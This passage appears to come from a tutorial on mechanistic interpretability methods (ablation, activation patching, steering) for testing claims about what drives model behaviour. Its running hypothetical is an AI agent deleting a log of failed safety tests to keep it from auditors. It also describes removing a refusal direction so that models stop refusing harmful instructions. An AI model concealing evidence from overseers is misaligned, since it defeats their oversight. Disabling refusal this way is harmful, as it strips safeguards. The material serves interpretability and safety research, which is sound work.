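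Sometimes other components change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. After one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more to the answer, and some MLP layers that normally suppress the most likely token suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper warns that more important components may be more robust to ablation.

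Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution that ablation had removed.

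Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the others' shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, but Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% to it in their own experiments.

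GPT-2 Small has three main attention heads that supply the right name on the Mary-and-John task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

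Separate tests can miss this. For example, if the output is 2 × max(a, b) and both a and b equal 1, setting either one alone to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head with and without the main heads in place, and look for candidates whose effect grows when the main heads are removed. By this measure, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

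Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components activate after an ablation. In four models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect, and many later components opposed them even before any ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and a later component subtracts 1.5, of which 1 is a response to the neuron. Ablating the neuron removes the 2, but the later component then subtracts only 0.5, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 52 opposed the signal in this way, and their opposition shrank in proportion to it.

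This explanation may not cover every case. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), hiding the ablated heads' direct output from selected later heads released the heads that suppress the answer but did not trigger the backup heads. Whatever the explanation, a small drop in performance can understate how much the model normally relies on a component.

The result can also depend on how the representation is removed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) concerns attention heads involved in both flattering users and lying. In one 70-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating the 57 heads had no more effect than ablating random ones, but removing a direction changed behaviour by 10.5 percentage points. In another model, mean ablation showed no effect because the behaviour was already close to its maximum rate.

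A null result may be only weak evidence against involvement. In the earlier calculation for the deleted log, a large drop in deletions had a probability of 0.7 if concealment was helping to produce the deletion and 0.05 if it was not. The probability of seeing no such drop is therefore 0.3 if concealment was involved and 0.95 if it was not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.32, which would lower the probability of involvement from 20% to 7%. If spare copies and self-repair raise the probability of seeing no drop despite involvement from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.63 and the probability of involvement falls only to 14%.

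### What a controlled ablation supports

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction that separates positive from negative text. When they ablated it while a model classified film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. With chance at 50%, a loss of that size would reduce 90% accuracy to about 60%. Ablating the direction only at commas removed 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Commas express no sentiment, so this suggests that the model stores a clause's sentiment at the comma and uses it later.

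This supports an involvement claim, namely that information along the direction helps the model classify these reviews, on average, compared with the value that replaced it. The result does not establish that the model uses the direction the same way on other kinds of text, or that the direction affected the classification of any particular review. An average can also hide opposite effects. If an ablation makes an agent delete more files in half the tests and fewer in the other half, the overall rate may not change.

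For the deleted log, an adequate claim would be that, across 200 test projects, replacing the activation's component along this direction in layer 20 with its average value reduced the deletion rate from 90% to 30%. This claim leaves out the word "concealment" because that label needs its own presence claim, as did the label "truth" for features that mostly pushed a model towards answering "True".

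Several controls make such a result more convincing:

| Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Remove random directions, matched in number and size | General disruption |
| Repeat the ablation with a different replacement value | Effects of the replacement itself |
| Train new probes on the ablated layer and on later layers | Incomplete removal or rebuilt information |
| Test related properties and other tasks | Collateral damage |
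| Give the removed property back and see whether behaviour recovers | Loss of something other than the property |
| Ablate suspected copies and backups together | Compensation that hides an effect |
| Check that the behaviour has room to change | Rates already near 0% or 100% |

Matching the number of directions is not enough, because one direction may carry far more of the activation than another. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in a vision model with a change of the same size, at the same position, that is unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Matching is difficult when the ablation is large. For Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* links induction to 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so any comparison set spread across the same layers must include many of them.

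Even a well-matched random control tests only for general disruption. The 0.05 in the likelihood ratio must also account for damage to related concepts, such as deleting files, and random directions seldom overlap much with those. So even if just 1 in 100 random directions reduced deletions as much as the concealment direction does, that would not justify lowering the 0.05 to 0.01, which would raise the ratio from 14 to 70. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, similarly describes the random control in amnesic probing as addressing only the number of dimensions removed.

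Elazar and colleagues restored the property by attaching the correct label to each stripped activation and retraining the output stage. Word accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed more than the grammatical relations. A full recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retrained stage may use the labels in a way the original model did not.

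No search for backup representations can be exhaustive. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the components that track whether something is alive, then repeats the original search on the rest of the network. The repeated search finds no strong, compact backup, but it could have missed one spread over many components or active only on other kinds of text.

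## What replacing activations with those from another run shows

An ablation may remove everything a component contributes, including information about the text's language or a landmark's name. Activation patching replaces the component's activations with those from a run on another prompt, so it changes only what differs between the two prompts. The conclusions researchers can draw from a patch therefore depend on which prompts they choose.

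### Clean and corrupted prompts

Researchers usually pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, with a very similar corrupted prompt that leads to a different output. As in the earlier example with landmarks, they save activations from one run, substitute them into the other, and measure how far this moves the second run's output towards the first's. They repeat the patch for every layer, token position or component of interest, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

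To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers would patch in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in". Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model stores the language. Patching does not reveal components that treat both prompts alike. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal which components handle the two people, but not which ones make the model answer with a country.

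For the agent that deleted the log of failed safety tests, the clean prompt could contain the employee's real note, "keep this away from the auditors", and the corrupted prompt could instead contain "confidential, for the auditors only". Both notes mark the log as confidential, but only the real one is a request to hide it. If the agent was just clearing out confidential files, it should delete the log in both runs, and there would be no difference in behaviour to explain by patching.

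A common score for a patch into the corrupted run uses the logit difference from each run:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean prompt is the earlier sentence about Mary and John at the store, but with John giving the apple, so that the model should complete it with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1.5, the score is

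(1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 75%

With only these two names possible, the probability of "Mary" has risen from 5% to 82%.

A patch can score 50% without restoring anything if it damages the model until both names are equally likely, which moves the logit difference from −3 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each answer's logit separately.

Researchers also use different denominators. If the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch into the clean run that lowers it to 1 has moved it a third of the way to the corrupted value but two thirds of the way to 0. A paper could report either fraction as the share of the behaviour that the patch removed.

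### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour comes back. Noising copies one from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks down. The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An AND circuit produces the behaviour only if both are 1, and an OR circuit produces it if at least one is.

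| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour returns |
| Restore A and B in the corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |
| Break A in the clean run | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour continues |
| Break A and B in the clean run | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. Backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones, behave roughly like an OR circuit, so noising the main heads alone understates their importance.

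"Sufficient" here means sufficient given everything else in the corrupted run, including whatever the two prompts share, and other components may also contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because that output was computed in the clean run, where both words were present. Restoring only the head's output fails because "Peace" is still missing. Noising, by contrast, identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

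A component doesn't have to pass both tests to support a claim of involvement. If patching the concealment information from some location into the run with the harmless note restores the deletion, that information can contribute to the deletion, even if noising it has no effect because the model has another copy. If noising the information stops the deletion but denoising it doesn't bring the deletion back, the information probably works together with something else. Researchers who report only one result should say which direction they patched in.

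### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of patching. It studies the Mary-and-John task, which is called indirect object identification because the model has to name the person who receives the object. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

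Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. An ordinary patch changes a head's output for every later component, whereas path patching changes it only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They took the replacement values from runs on sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

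Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, the "name movers", put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of the right name.

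Path patching then pointed to four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. These four depend on other heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, which together list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this kind of backward search.

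The circuit is impressive, but it doesn't fully explain how GPT-2 Small does the task. It failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' tests, and it leaves out the MLP layers. The model still did the task well when the researchers removed any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all of those layers at once.

To measure how well a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate what percentage of the full model's logit difference remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score is very sensitive to the ablation method. They list six choices that researchers make when ablating, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to replace a component's output for all later components or only for some. Seven earlier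 studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

The choice of reference texts for mean ablation, for example, can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, and a component outside the circuit contributes 1 of this by boosting the name movers whenever a name is repeated. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging the component's output over those sentences preserves its contribution, and the circuit scores 100%. Averaging over sentences with three different names removes the contribution, and the same circuit scores 2.5/3.5, or 71%. Wang and colleagues chose three-name sentences for this reason. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

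### A patch that activates an unused route

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole component, but it can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with the toy network described earlier, which turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and reads its output along (0, 2, 1). The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is "dormant", meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

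Suppose the current input is 1 and researchers patch from a run with input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They choose the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the first two coordinates. The current activation extends 1/√2 along v and the other extends 5/√2. The patch therefore adds

(5/√2 − 1/√2)v = (2, 2, 0)

which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly what the network would produce for an input of 5.

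| Direction patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The inputs differ in the first coordinate, and patching the mixed direction adds half of that difference to the second coordinate, which changes the output. If we look only at the output, this patch is as successful as patching the coordinate that carries the signal.

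Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's output in the intended way. They searched for information about which of the two names comes first in the sentence, both in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it.

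The problem is likely to occur in an MLP. This one computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above that the model tends to give the wrong one a higher probability.

| Location | Whole location patched | Learned direction | Direction without its unread part |
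|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that can't influence later layers eliminated most of the effect. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the direction's effect hardly depended on the part that the name movers' attention doesn't use.

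Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that a successful patch needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that it is an ordinary fact about how networks represent information.

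They argue that the test for the illusion also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third coordinate carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the first of these has no effect on the output. Patching with only the second gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third coordinate also counts as an illusion by this test.

This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the gap larger, but patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) rescaled to length 1 gives an output of 5. They are still right that the test can't distinguish genuine directions from misleading ones in this network, because the misleading direction leaves a remainder that points the same way and so also gives 5 after rescaling. Without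 rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's 1.8.

Patching the whole component works better. If the first two coordinates form one component, like an MLP, and the third is the residual stream that bypasses it, the patch gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. GPT-2 Small's MLP behaved similarly, with an effect of −8%.

However, this depends on where one draws the boundaries between components. Wu and colleagues point out that one can rewrite the toy network in rotated coordinates, where the mixed direction carries the input and another direction cancels the extra copy, much as x − x + x equals x. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but reply that in real models such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that it would be surprising if every MLP along the way contained signals that exactly cancel.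 The result with random weights makes their reading more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP effect too small to matter, since the patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time. They note that removing half of the logit difference could mean a fall in probability from only 50.5% to 50.25%. But the average difference in this experiment was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial effect, even if it rarely changes the answer. It cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

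Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, so the direction may work only for that pair.

The two groups largely agree on what happens inside GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the name-order information in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any in the MLP. An involvement claim depends more on whether the model uses the route when nobody intervenes than on whether the result is called an "illusion". In the toy network, the second coordinate is 0 on every input, so patching the mixed direction shows that researchers can control the output this way, but not how the network normally produces it. This route is an example of what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway.

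Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state their assumption that a patch activates no such pathway. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section setting out its assumptions.

### Testing a higher-level causal model

A single successful patch is compatible with many explanations. Causal abstraction narrows them down by requiring a network to match the predictions of a simpler causal model across many patches (called interchange interventions in this framework).

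Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds the first two and then adds the third. Their causal model has an intermediate variable S for the sum of the first two, and they suspect that a certain activation holds S. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace that activation with its value from a run on (5, 4, 10). In the causal model, S changes from 3 to 9 while the third number stays at 3, so the answer should be 12.

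| What the patched activation holds | Output after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| The first number | 10 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 |
| The final answer | 19 |

The prediction of 12 is informative because neither run produces that answer by itself. An output of 19 would also be a large effect, but would show only that the activation carries the other run's final answer. Wu and colleagues criticize the factual-recall experiment for this reason, since the patch only had to make the model give the other prompt's answer.

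Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of patches for which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. At 100%, the causal model faithfully describes the network under the interventions tested. The score depends on the choice of prompt pairs, because a patch should change nothing when both prompts give the variable the same value. If half the pairs were like this, a patch with no effect would score 50%.

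For the Mary-and-John task, Wu and colleagues tested a causal model that determines whether the repeated name came first in the sentence, then uses this to select the other name. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached 70% accuracy, compared with 4% for the MLP, though 70% still leaves a good deal unexplained.

Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that only one causal model fits the network. In the addition example, an activation that held the first two numbers separately would also give 12. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models may fit the same network, especially when the network is complex and the causal models are simple. Causal abstraction adds to an involvement claim by giving evidence of what the information does, namely that the activation affects the output as S should on many inputs.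 It doesn't show that the network has no other way of computing the answer.

### Information spread over many positions

Wu and colleagues found that no single attention head in layer 8 was enough to carry the name-order information. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found a more extreme case while studying how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals, followed by a new word. From layer 4 onwards, a probe on the last token of the examples identified with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the prompt contained.

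They then tried to switch the task by patching, for instance by inserting activations from prompts that ask for uppercase into prompts whose examples repeat a word. If the patch worked, "cat" would produce "CAT" instead of "cat cat". Replacing the activation at that last token never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Setting it to zero in layer 14 didn't reduce the model's accuracy either. As in the counting model, high probe accuracy at a location did not mean that patching it would change the answer.

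But replacing the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8 made the model write the word in capitals in 96% of 50 tests. Patching only the examples' answers had the same effect 94% of the time, while patching only their inputs never did. For three pairs of tasks that transferred well, Cheng and Zhang also varied how many answer tokens they replaced.

| Answer tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
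|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the task transferred | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

One explanation is that the tokens hold many copies of the information, and the model keeps doing the original task unless nearly all the copies change. A single copy would then fail both the denoising and the noising test, because restoring or breaking it alone would have no effect, even though the copies together determine the output.

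The 96% comes from one of the most favourable pairs of tasks. Across all 56 pairs the average was 16.7%, and only 7 pairs reached 50%. The patch also seems to have transferred partly the format of the answer. Switching from capitals to capitals followed by a full stop failed completely, but switching between two sets of labels for the same sentiment task, "positive/negative" and "good/bad", worked at least 95% of the time. Inserting the activations in shuffled positions still transferred the capitals task in 55% of tests, so their exact arrangement mattered only partly. "Task identity" may therefore be too broad a label for what the patch transferred.

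Replacing the activations of every example is also close to replacing the examples themselves, so success is weak evidence about where in the prompt the information is. Comparing layers is more informative. Transfer for the capitals task fell from 96% at layer 8 to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16, which suggests that by then the model had passed most of the necessary information to later tokens. Adding noise at the start of the new question lowered accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14, so that position was necessary for the answer, but patching it alone wasn't enough to transfer the task.

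For the deleted log, a patch at the last token before the delete command could likewise have no effect even though the employee's note influenced the deletion. Researchers could patch all the note's tokens at once. If patching them in an early layer stopped the deletion, researchers would learn little more than they could by editing the note. They would need to repeat the patch in later layers to find out when the information leaves those tokens and where it goes.

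## What steering a model along a direction shows

Unlike patching, steering lets researchers choose the size of the change, since they add αv, a multiple of a direction v, to the activation. A large enough α can often change what a model does, but researchers may learn little from such a large change about how the model works when nobody intervenes.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

The simplest way to get v is to subtract one average activation from another. For a concealment direction, researchers would take the average over texts about concealment and subtract the average over similar texts about other things. In a popular version called contrastive activation addition (CAA), the texts come in pairs that share a question but give opposite answers.

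The weights of a trained probe also define a direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relationship between characters, then steered the model along the probe's direction while it generated the story. An SAE provides one direction for each feature in its dictionary. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) averaged the directions of ten features that fire more often when a model refuses a request.

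The value of α means little by itself. Joad and colleagues steered along directions of length 1 with α = 100 in one model and α = 2.5 in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. Jung and colleagues measure the added vector in standard deviations of the activations' natural spread along v. Suppose v has length 1, α is 12, the activations have an average length of 120, and their standard deviation along v is 3. The added vector is then 10% of the average activation's length but four standard deviations along v, further than almost any ordinary text would move the activation in that direction.

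### A behaviour plotted against strength

Suppose researchers restart the agent just before it deletes the log of failed safety tests and steer it along the concealment direction with strength α. Setting α = 1 adds the difference between the model's average activations on text about concealment and on text about other things. Suppose the logit for deleting the log minus the logit for keeping it is 2.2 + 1.5α.

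| α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −0.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Deletion rate | 31% | 67% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

Every step changes the logit difference by 1.5. But going from 0 to −1 lowers the deletion rate by 23 points, while going from 0 to 1 raises it by only 8, because the agent was already deleting the log nine times out of ten. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fit a line to the logit differences and call its slope "steerability", which is 1.5 here. A negative slope would mean that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

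At α = −10 the formula predicts practically no deletions. But a real agent might be writing gibberish at that setting, which would also give a deletion rate of 0%, so someone has to check that the steered output is coherent. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had a language model score steered text for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. They found that steering and similar interventions often made the text less coherent, and that prompting the model worked better.

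### From an effect to a cause

*Line of Sight* (2025), which steers the captions that a model writes for images, argues that researchers who want to conclude that a model uses a direction must show that the direction affects the output. This is a reasonable requirement, but meeting it is not enough. The usual inference has three steps:

1. Adding v produces behaviour B.
2. Therefore v carries concept C.
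3. Therefore C drives B in ordinary runs.

### Does adding the vector produce the behaviour?

Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two models. The effect varied greatly from question to question, and in several sets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The average can still rise in such cases. For example, if steering raises the logit difference by 2 on 55% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average gain is 0.65.

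Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters "A" and "B" when they built the vectors, but the models were still easier to steer when the intended answer was "A" for some behaviours, and when it was "B" for others.

Average effects seem more dependable. Raj chose steering strengths for seven behaviours in four models, then tested them unchanged on new questions. The gains on the old and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. Preserving the models' other abilities was harder. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on any of three general benchmarks, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

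Researchers can partly predict which steering vectors will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired activations point the same way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the average difference and how well steering works. These results are compatible, since the average difference may be large even when the individual differences point in many directions.

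Steering can also fail when a feature is easy to decode. Of the four models that Jung and colleagues probed, Gemma had the most accurate probes, but steering it strongly in either direction produced fewer relationship events and many degenerate stories.

### Does the vector carry the concept?

A difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares CAA vectors with random vectors of the same length. On a standardised scale, the average effect was 4.9 with the original answer labels and about zero with the labels reversed. A vector that carried only the concept should have had a similar effect in both cases, while one that carried only the label should have had the opposite effect when the labels were reversed. The average of about zero suggests that the vectors carried both the concept and the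 label.

A steering vector can also combine two concepts that a safety researcher needs to separate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tests nine ways of steering a model's awareness of being evaluated. One, based on the contrast between fictional and real situations, shifted that awareness but was also tied to harmfulness. If a model steered this way behaves worse, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or the vector may have pushed it towards harm.

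Different concepts can also produce the same behaviour. Joad and colleagues built directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions were quite different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to identify which concept a vector carries.

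Researchers usually compare v with random vectors of the same length. Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text about equally. After this adjustment, a vector for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had an average effect of 4.23, and none of 320 random vectors matched it.

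As with ablation, a random control rules out little beyond general disruption. Luo and colleagues also built 320 vectors from the original pairs of texts, randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector failed their strict test. But all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the real vector, making them nearly copies of it. For the concealment vector, a comparison with vectors for specific rival concepts, such as "confidential documents" or "deleting files", would be more informative.

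### Does the concept drive the behaviour in ordinary runs?

Like patching, steering can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, such as the dormant second coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. That network turns an input of 1 into the hidden state (1, 0, 1) and computes its output as the dot product of that state with (0, 2, 1), so adding 2 × (0, 1, 0) to the hidden state raises the output from 1 to 5.

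In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested how natural successful steering is. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model examples of translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Then they added a vector at one layer, at the last token, to restore the task. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations at that layer and every later one with those from a correct prompt.

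| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Full steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |

The percentages are shares of the gain from replacing the activations at all those layers. The full vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made things worse. In Qwen, three comparison vectors worked at least as well as the real one, so the effect was not specific to the real vector's direction.

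These results cover one layer and one token in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well. A natural-sized change might also fail because the information is spread over many tokens, as in Cheng and Zhang's patching experiments. Still, the full vectors did not work by recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer and token.

Other effects need much weaker steering. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the median prompt switched between refusal and compliance when steered by about 0.7 to 2.5 times the difference between the average activations for the two. Jung and colleagues, however, got the intended shifts in both directions only at 16 and 32 standard deviations. At 32, relationship events rose by 26 percentage points or fell by 33, depending on the sign of the steering, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards such events contained no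 significant events.

A stricter test checks whether later layers use the new value as the concept requires. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a puzzle's hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the activation so that it held the opposite state. The models applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the move, the answer changed to match. In the first version, a steering vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state.

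Researchers could test the concealment vector in a similar way. If it makes the agent act on information about concealment, the steered agent should hide the log from the auditors but still show it to the employee who wanted it hidden. If the agent instead deletes any file it comes across, the vector probably just promotes deletion.

### Why inhibition is closer to a test of involvement

In the toy network, removing the second coordinate has no effect because it is already 0. Inhibiting a naturally active direction removes something the model computed, so if the behaviour becomes less common, the direction was probably contributing to it. Amplifying a direction may add something that an ordinary run never contains.

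A negative α can also push the activation to an artificial value. Suppose the activation's component along v is 8 when the employee's note asks for concealment and averages 2 when the note is harmless. Subtracting 6 brings it to an ordinary value, but subtracting 20 gives −12, which is as artificial as a huge amplification. In the toy network, adding −2 × (0, 1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to −3 through the same unused route. An inhibition should therefore stop at a value that harmless texts produce. This makes it similar to mean ablation and subject to the same problems, such as backup copies that hide an effect.

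Suppose, using invented numbers for the deleted log, that strong amplification makes deletions more common with probability 0.8 if concealment was helping to produce them, and 0.5 if it was not, because strong amplification can also act through other routes. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises the probability that concealment was involved from 20% to 29%. If a carefully limited inhibition has the probabilities used earlier for ablation, 0.7 and 0.05, the ratio is 14 and the probability rises from 20% to 78%.

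### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report the best-known case in which adding a direction and removing it give consistent results, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then selected one of the resulting vectors.

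Removing this direction at every layer and position sharply reduced the models' refusals of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The steering was also moderate in strength, since Arditi and colleagues added the average difference only once.

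This is good evidence of involvement, because the removal affected a direction that was active when the models refused. The agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arditi and colleagues selected the vector for passing both on a validation set. The refusal label is also uncertain, because harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in content as well as in the response they get. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. A model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

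Later work also showed that the direction is not unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for vectors that induce refusal when added and prevent it when removed. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also control refusal, as long as no direction has a negative weight.

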